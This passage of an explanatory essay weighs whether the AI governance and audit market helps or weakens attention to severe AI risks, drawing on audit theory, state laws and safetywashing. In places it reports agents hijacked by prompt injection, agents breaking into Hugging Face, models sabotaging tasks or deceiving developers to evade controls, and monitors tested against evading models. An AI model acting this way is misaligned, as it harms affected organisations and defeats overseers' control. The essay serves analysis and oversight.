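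They then examined which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent stayed within one field, with about 47 per cent between safety researchers and 36 per cent between ethics researchers. The other 17 per cent crossed the divide, compared with the roughly half that would have done so if authors had chosen their partners without regard to field.

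The connections between the fields also depend on very few people and papers. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. Removing the 200 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations that stayed within a single field to 89.7 per cent.

The divide is real, but the headline figure may exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stayed within their own fields. These figures match the overall 83.1 per cent exactly if the calculation has only two groups of authors. Yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network matched terms from both fields. The calculation seems either to leave out these authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, or to assign each of them to one side. The study also excludes preprints and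 company blog posts, where much alignment research first appears.

Above all, the study covers academic AI ethics, not enterprise software. The lender's compliance manager, Credo AI's sales staff and an ISO auditor would not appear in it unless they also published at these conferences. Enterprise governance took words such as fairness and accountability from the ethics codes, but many ethics scholars want stronger regulation and more power for affected communities, which a company can't buy as software. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how far alignment researchers are from the governance market.

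*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI, and compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on research before release, especially alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems in use, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on subjects including healthcare, finance, misinformation, hallucinations and copyright.

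Governance platforms claim to handle several of these gaps. Because the lender works in finance and worries about bias, it gets limited help from this research and may get more from a vendor that monitors real loan decisions. Companies do not publish everything they do, and Anthropic or OpenAI could study these problems privately, using records of how customers use their products. Outsiders seldom see such records, and Strauss and colleagues recommend giving researchers more access to them.

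### Where the two fields do the same work

AI agents have given the two fields more problems in common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) updates a 2025 list of research priorities, partly because people now deploy more capable agents. IBM added agents to its Atlas in 2025 for much the same reason.

The overlap is clearest in tests for prompt injection attacks, such as an instruction hidden in an applicant's bank statement. The test is the same whether the tester works for a bank or studies how models decide whom to obey. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's US AI Safety Institute, reports such tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The best existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, and a new one that the testers developed for that model worked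 81 per cent.

Both fields also monitor AI agents. *What is AI agent security?*, by IBM's Belcic and Stryker, defines the subject to include both outside attacks and agents' own unintended actions. A log of an agent's actions can help with either, even before anyone knows the cause.

Here the lender could borrow directly from Greenblatt and colleagues. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions a month, 20 of them are deliberately wrong, and loan officers have time to review 50. If they pick 50 at random, they will find one of the 20 on average. If a simpler model ranks all the decisions by how suspicious they look, and 15 of the bad ones are in its top 50, the officers can find all 15. Guardian agents work in a similar way. Greenblatt and colleagues also test the monitor against a model that is trying to get past it, which a vendor might not do.

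Incident-reporting laws cover concerns of both fields. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" both for high-risk systems, such as the loan agent, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, also covers deception by models, which alignment researchers study. Developers must report, generally within 15 days, when a model deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A compliance department would be familiar with the form and the deadline but would need an alignment researcher to determine whether the model had deceived anyone.

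Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, used to be far removed from commercial products, but some of its tools now run in them. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that take as input a model's internal activity as it processes a conversation. A probe might estimate whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. It adds little computation because the model has already done most of it. The researchers found that probes trained on short conversations often failed on long ones, and they developed versions that worked better. Google then used probes in Gemini to detect misuse.

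Researchers could use the same technique to detect signs that a model is deceiving its user, but they would first need reliable examples of deception to train the probe, and these are much harder to collect than requests for malware. The lender cannot install a probe itself, but it could ask the developer whether one is running, what it is trained to detect, and whether customers are told when it detects something.

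## Does the market help or weaken attention to severe risks?

The lender can ask its model's developer about probes, but it can't make the developer install one. People disagree about whether a market with so little power over developers still makes a catastrophe less likely, has no effect, or makes one more likely by creating a false impression that somebody is in control.

### Who pays, who sees the result and what happens next

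The seven cases differ most in what follows a bad result:

| Case | Who pays | What the examiners look at | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audits | The employer | Selection rates by sex and race | The public, if the employer posts the audit | The employer may keep using the tool |
| Governance platforms | The company that uses the AI | Staff's answers, some tests and live data | The customer | The customer decides, though some products can block an action |
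| Analyst rankings | Buyers and vendors | Product features and vendors' briefings | Subscribers, and readers of vendors' free copies | The vendor gets a lower place or none |
| Consultancy and assurance | The client | Policies, controls and records | The client, sometimes an investor or the public | The client decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified company | A sample of its procedures | The public sees only the certificate | The company makes corrections or loses the certificate |
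| AIUC-1 | The company that builds the agent | Test results and documents | Customers who ask | The company repairs the agent, and insurers pay for some losses |
| METR's work at OpenAI | METR took no fee | Agents' transcripts and messages | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI decides |

In every case, the company being examined pays the examiner, supplies most of the information, or both. The results differ more in how public they are. New York's law makes employers post some unflattering figures on their websites, whereas a consultant's review or an ISO auditor's findings normally stay private.

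None of these examiners can order a company to stop using or training a dangerous system. AIUC's insurers come closest to having a stake in the outcome because they lose money when an insured agent fails, but their losses are capped far below the cost of a catastrophe.

### Capacity that severe risks would also need

The best defence of the market is probably Dafoe's idea of "scalable governance", which means work on today's problems that will also help with extreme ones. AIUC's founders apply this idea commercially. They want to start by insuring against mistaken refunds and leaked data, and to extend the same methods to much larger losses.

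Suppose a developer discovers that one of its language models sabotages certain tasks, and tells every customer to stop using it. A company with 300 AI systems and a complete registry could find the affected ones within minutes. If each of those had a named owner and a control that could block its actions, the company could shut them all down the same day. A company without this preparation might spend weeks asking departments which models they use. The preparation would be just as useful if the model merely had a bug, so companies may pay for it even if they never think about severe risks.

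The market also trains and employs auditors, whom governments may need later. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the verification organisations can assess both AI systems and models. Firms that already audit hiring tools or management systems could be among the first to apply.

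One reply is that this capacity is poorly suited to severe risks. The lender's registry would not have helped when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and knowing how to check impact ratios doesn't enable an auditor to judge whether a model is hiding its aims.

The OpenAI case offers a more serious reply. OpenAI had security alerts, on-call staff and an incident procedure, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face two weeks after an alert. Singh concludes that oversight does not grow automatically with the number of agents. More monitoring produces more records, but a reviewer who understands one agent's task can miss how its discovery helped another agent. Adding reviewers doesn't help unless someone combines their findings to judge whether the work should continue. The market's defenders can accept this and still argue that a company with alerts but no clear authority to stop a system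 is closer to a solution than a company with neither. But they can't assume that inventories and logs will lead to that authority, because the company loses something each time someone uses it.

### How symbols can replace the thing they stand for

Critics who think the market dilutes safety can draw on three scholars who studied earlier kinds of compliance. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing can spread without anyone learning much from it. Checking work directly is expensive and requires specialists, so auditors tend to check the organisation's internal controls instead. The organisation then produces records that suit the auditors, and may rearrange its work to produce better records. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually call for more auditing.

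Applied to AI, Power's account predicts that auditors will examine management systems more often than models, and that failures will increase demand for audits. ISO/IEC 42001 clearly fits the first prediction. California's new laws partly fit it, since they define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. As for the second prediction, the laws came within two months of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, but legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the break-ins can't have been the original reason for them.

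Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how compliance programmes influence courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not say which policies or offices employers needed to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. After most large employers had adopted these measures, judges began to treat having them as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to restrain end up defining what counts as obeying it.

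In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer was innocent. They did so most often when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intent.

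*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) later analysed the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining them. The pattern was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favourable to employees. This doesn't prove that the structures changed the outcome, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite its policies to justify the decision. Still, the theory gives reason to worry that courts will rely heavily on AI certificates and governance programmes, because a model's hidden aims are at least as hard to observe as an employer's intent.

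Ari Waldman, a law professor, found the same process in privacy compliance, the business from which many governance platforms came. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and software vendors. Laws such as the GDPR are meant to reduce risks to the people whose data a company holds, but many compliance programmes concentrate on the company's own risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Vendors sell software that produces the records a company would need to defend itself. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with a colleague who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

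The symbols can mislead regulators too. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Google to get regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. The first one concluded that Google's controls were effective, but Waldman read a redacted copy and found that the evidence consisted almost entirely of Google's own statements.

In a shorter article, *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection*, Waldman accepts that vendors can help companies that lack expertise. He objects when a vendor's programmers build their own reading of a law into a product, where the public can't see or challenge it. Credo AI's policy packs carry this risk. If a pack left out a duty under the EU AI Act, a lender without specialist lawyers might never notice. If hundreds of companies bought the same pack, regulators might come to see the omission as normal practice.

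Together, Power, Edelman and Waldman give a plausible account of how attention to severe risks could decline without anyone intending it. A frontier developer adopts a management system, its auditors check the records, customers and judges accept the resulting certificate, and its directors then see no reason to ask whether the next model might resist being shut down.

The main reply is that formal structures sometimes work. Krieger and colleagues themselves cite a study of American employers by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), which found that agreements with a federal regulator setting goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. Formal structures seem to work when someone can hold the organisation to a measurable goal. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion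 of Edelman's main book, also considers when symbolic structures might be effective and treats the question as open.

Waldman's pessimism about privacy programmes is also open to dispute. The host of TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* accepts many of his criticisms but considers such programmes "generally a good thing". Waldman himself grants that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and that the threat of a large fine can get executives to take a law seriously. For AI, the research on employers suggests writing rules that an outsider can check, such as OpenAI's new instruction to pause a test unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An outsider could not check whether a company had met a general duty to consider loss of control.

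### Audit washing and safetywashing

Researchers call it "audit washing" when an inadequate audit makes an inadequate system look trustworthy. The study of DNA software by Jin and colleagues gives an unusually detailed account of how a standard can permit it. The software, known as probabilistic genotyping software, analyses samples that may contain DNA from several people. It reports a likelihood ratio:

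likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it is not. Laboratories have to test the software before they use it in criminal cases, and ASB 018, an American standard from 2020, sets requirements for these tests. The tests are meant to show which kinds of samples the software handles unreliably, so that laboratories can avoid using it on them.

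The five audits that Jin and colleagues examined did not achieve this. One problem was that an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample. In a 2021 New York City audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples that contained five people's DNA, and the software then missed some of the real contributors. Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the correct number, which an analyst in a real case would not know. The New York report claimed that a trained analyst would notice certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested this.

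The laboratories also failed to decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable. Maryland's laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, meaning that the software wrongly favoured the conclusion that a person's DNA was absent, yet reported that the software had performed "as expected". No laboratory in the five audits used the errors it found to rule out a type of sample.

A federal court nevertheless counted compliance with ASB 018 and a second set of guidelines in favour of admitting this kind of evidence, much as Edelman's theory would predict. But in two other federal cases, judges looked at the testing itself and excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. An audit that sets clear limits can therefore protect a defendant.

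The study shows what the standard allows but doesn't measure how often laboratories take advantage of it. All five reports concern the same product, STRmix, and come from a voluntary collection that would hold about 100 reports if every American user contributed. Three of the audits were finished before the standard existed, and only the Maryland audit claims to comply with it. Jin and colleagues also chose the most permissive reading of each requirement.

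A standard for frontier models could fail in the same way. If it required developers to "address" biological misuse without setting a limit in advance, a developer could find that its model gave substantial help with a pathogen, call the result expected and release the model anyway. AIUC-1's requirement on catastrophic misuse already has this weakness because it doesn't define an unacceptable test result.

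Safety researchers' own measurements have a related problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) finds, across dozens of models, that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training, so developers can present gains in capability as progress in safety. If the lender's policy required a minimum score on such a benchmark, the lender could meet it by switching to a newer model. That model might well make fewer mistakes with loan applications, but its score would be little evidence of whether it would deceive anyone. The paper recommends defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general improvements in AI. Until they do, a company that buys its evidence from safety researchers may be misled much as one that buys a weak audit is.

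### Two separate jobs

The market may instead have almost no effect on severe risks. A hospital kitchen's hygiene certificate neither causes nor prevents an accident in a virus laboratory, and it would be wrong to blame the kitchen inspector for ignoring viruses. Trout and Dafoe give the economic reason, which is that buyers care about product failures, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt people other than the buyers.

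This view fits most of what companies buy. The lender wants to know whether its loan agent discriminates, and its decisions about that won't change how OpenAI tests a research model. The two fields also have different staff, training and conferences. If they are separate, a fall in sales of governance platforms would hurt loan applicants but leave the chance of a catastrophe about the same.

The separation is weakest at frontier developers, which sell to businesses and also create the severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic present the same certificate to every customer, and a customer who doesn't check its scope may assume it covers dangerous models.

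Newsom vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI in 2024. According to Xinhua, he objected that it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. Enterprise governance also starts from how a system is used, and here that approach helped justify rejecting a law about severe risks. The effect was brief, because California enacted its frontier AI law the following year.

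### People whom AI harms now

Some critics think both fields overlook the people AI already harms. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers. They pointed instead to exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their complaint was about people who warn of extreme risks, but a version of it applies to the governance market, whose customers are the companies that use AI rather than the people it affects.

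*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by who carries them out. A first-party audit is internal. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, such as one of the Big Four, which may adapt its findings to suit the client. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company and can be a researcher, journalist, regulator, campaign group or affected person. By this definition, New York's "independent" bias audits are second-party, because the employer hires the auditor.

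The definition matters because many people have learned about harmful systems from outsiders. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, which was biased against immigrants. They find that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers some access to data from the largest online platforms, while the EU AI Act gives researchers and campaign groups no comparable access to AI systems. They want the EU to provide such access, at least to high-risk systems.

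A lender's platform may hold a test that shows bias against a rejected loan applicant's neighbourhood, but neither she nor a journalist who takes up her case has a general right to see it. Even if the lender had a complete registry, a certificate and a clean audit, she would still not know why it rejected her.

The market's defenders can reply that it does address present harms. Bias is among the first things platforms test for, and loan applicants benefit if the lender corrects a fault, even if only to avoid a fine. People who study severe risks can reply that future victims also deserve protection, and that an engineered pandemic would probably hit poor people hardest. Both replies are reasonable, but the applicant still has no access to the evidence.

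The two groups of critics have more in common than their arguments suggest. Hugging Face and the loan applicant were both harmed by systems they had not bought and could not inspect. A right for outsiders to examine AI systems, with protection against companies that withdraw access when they dislike the findings, would help with discrimination today and with dangerous models later. The two groups would still compete for politicians' attention and for the time of a limited number of investigators.

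### Money, staff and lobbying

Spending on AI governance and funding for safety research come from different budgets. The lender pays for its platform from its compliance or IT budget, and if it cancelled the subscription, it would not send the money to alignment researchers. Comparing Gartner's estimates of governance spending ($275 million or $492 million in 2026) with total spending on safety research therefore would not show whether the market weakens attention to severe risks by taking resources away.

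Governments can also fund work that the market fails to support, as Britain has with its £11 million fund for assuring highly capable AI. The budgets of frontier developers would be a better test of how the market affects safety work, because these developers pay for both compliance and safety research. Researchers could check whether, after a developer first sought a certificate, its safety spending fell or its safety staff spent more hours collecting evidence for auditors. Neither Gartner's forecasts nor the British count of the industry measures these changes.

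The market can also draw staff away from organizations that work on severe risks. Kvist left Anthropic and Dattani left METR to found AIUC, and METR could presumably have used Dattani's help with its investigations. But both remained concerned about severe risks, which is partly why AIUC-1 mentions mass-casualty weapons. Companies have mostly assigned enterprise governance to their privacy, legal and IT staff, few of whom would otherwise have become alignment researchers. Any loss is therefore likely to involve a few people with rare skills, which a survey of job titles would miss.

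Lobbying could do more damage than either, if vendors persuaded governments to require their products in place of stronger rules. Recently, however, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that has counted IBM and ServiceNow among its members, opposed California's auditing laws. Gartner ranks both companies as Leaders in governance platforms. The alliance argued that a separate Californian system would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing. Governance software is a small part of what companies of that size sell, so they may lose more from regulation than they gain from new customers. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do.

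Colorado is a second example. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess high-risk systems every year. These requirements would have greatly benefited governance vendors. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that industry opposed the law during two years of political battles, the state postponed its deadline twice, and Elon Musk's company xAI filed a lawsuit in April 2026. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May. The new version, which Zweifel-Keegan calls narrower, applies from 1 January 2027.

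Businesses are still trying to soften Colorado's new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, which says it represents more than three million businesses. He asks Colorado to wait at least twelve months after it publishes the final rules, or to grant a grace period or stagger the deadlines. He also wants companies to have a chance to correct violations, and the rules to work with businesses' existing compliance systems. Compatibility with those systems would save the lender from collecting the same evidence twice, but it could also let companies' existing procedures determine what the law requires, as Edelman observed with civil rights law.

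These examples concern business in general and one frontier developer, so they are weak evidence of what specialist vendors such as Credo AI ask for in private. But they do suggest that such vendors have little control over the outcome.

### Standards as a legal defence

Edelman's theory predicts that legislators and courts will eventually accept companies' own structures as proof of good conduct. Colorado's 2024 law came close to this. It offered a defence to a company that discovered and corrected a violation itself and otherwise complied with NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable framework. A certificate would have helped to prove compliance but would not have been enough on its own. Colorado replaced the law before the defence took effect.

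A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar provision, which can protect a company that finds a violation through its own review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The EU AI Act instead presumes that a system meets a legal requirement if it follows a European standard that the EU has formally listed for that purpose. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but Xinhua's summary of the signed law mentions no such protection.

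Such defences give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, since finding them might spare the company punishment, and they give small firms a clearer idea of what the law expects. The danger depends on what the standard requires. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a defence based on it would partly reward a company for following rules it had written itself. That might be tolerable for a loan agent, since regulators can examine its decisions and order compensation. It would be much less tolerable for a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because no court could undo the harm and the developer could not pay for it.

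### Do governance programmes prevent incidents?

If governance programmes reliably reduced harm, most of the arguments that the market dilutes attention to severe risks would lose their force. Evidence from other fields is mixed but somewhat encouraging. The studies of ISO 14001 and of equal opportunity both found that some programmes were followed by better results.

The available figures for AI do not measure changes in real incidents. Gartner's survey did not compare incidents before and after a company bought a platform, and the success rates that AIUC's founders quote are for test attacks. The DNA study gives a small reason for caution. The three laboratories whose audits predated ASB 018 posted no updated reports after it appeared, although the standard advises laboratories to review old audits. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard did not change the laboratories'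 practices.

Simply counting incidents before and after a company starts a governance programme could give the wrong answer, because a good programme also finds incidents that nobody would otherwise have noticed. In this invented example, the programme works well:

| | Before the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 60 |
| Share that the company notices | 20% | 50% |
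| Incidents on record | 20 | 30 |

Incidents fall by 40 per cent, but the number the company records rises by 50 per cent. A regulator that relied on those records would conclude that the programme had made things worse, and executives who expected that reaction might prefer not to look for incidents.

Researchers could avoid this problem by using counts that don't depend on the company's own vigilance, such as complaints to a regulator, insurance claims or reports from organisations that an agent harmed. They could then follow similar companies that adopted a programme at different times. This might work for loan agents and hiring tools, which fail often enough to produce useful numbers. It would work poorly for severe risks, because the effect of a safeguard that halved a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe would not show up in any realistic count.

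For those risks, researchers would have to study near misses, which have the same reporting problem. Anthropic knows of its four incidents only because it searched its records. A developer that never searched would have none to report and would look safer.
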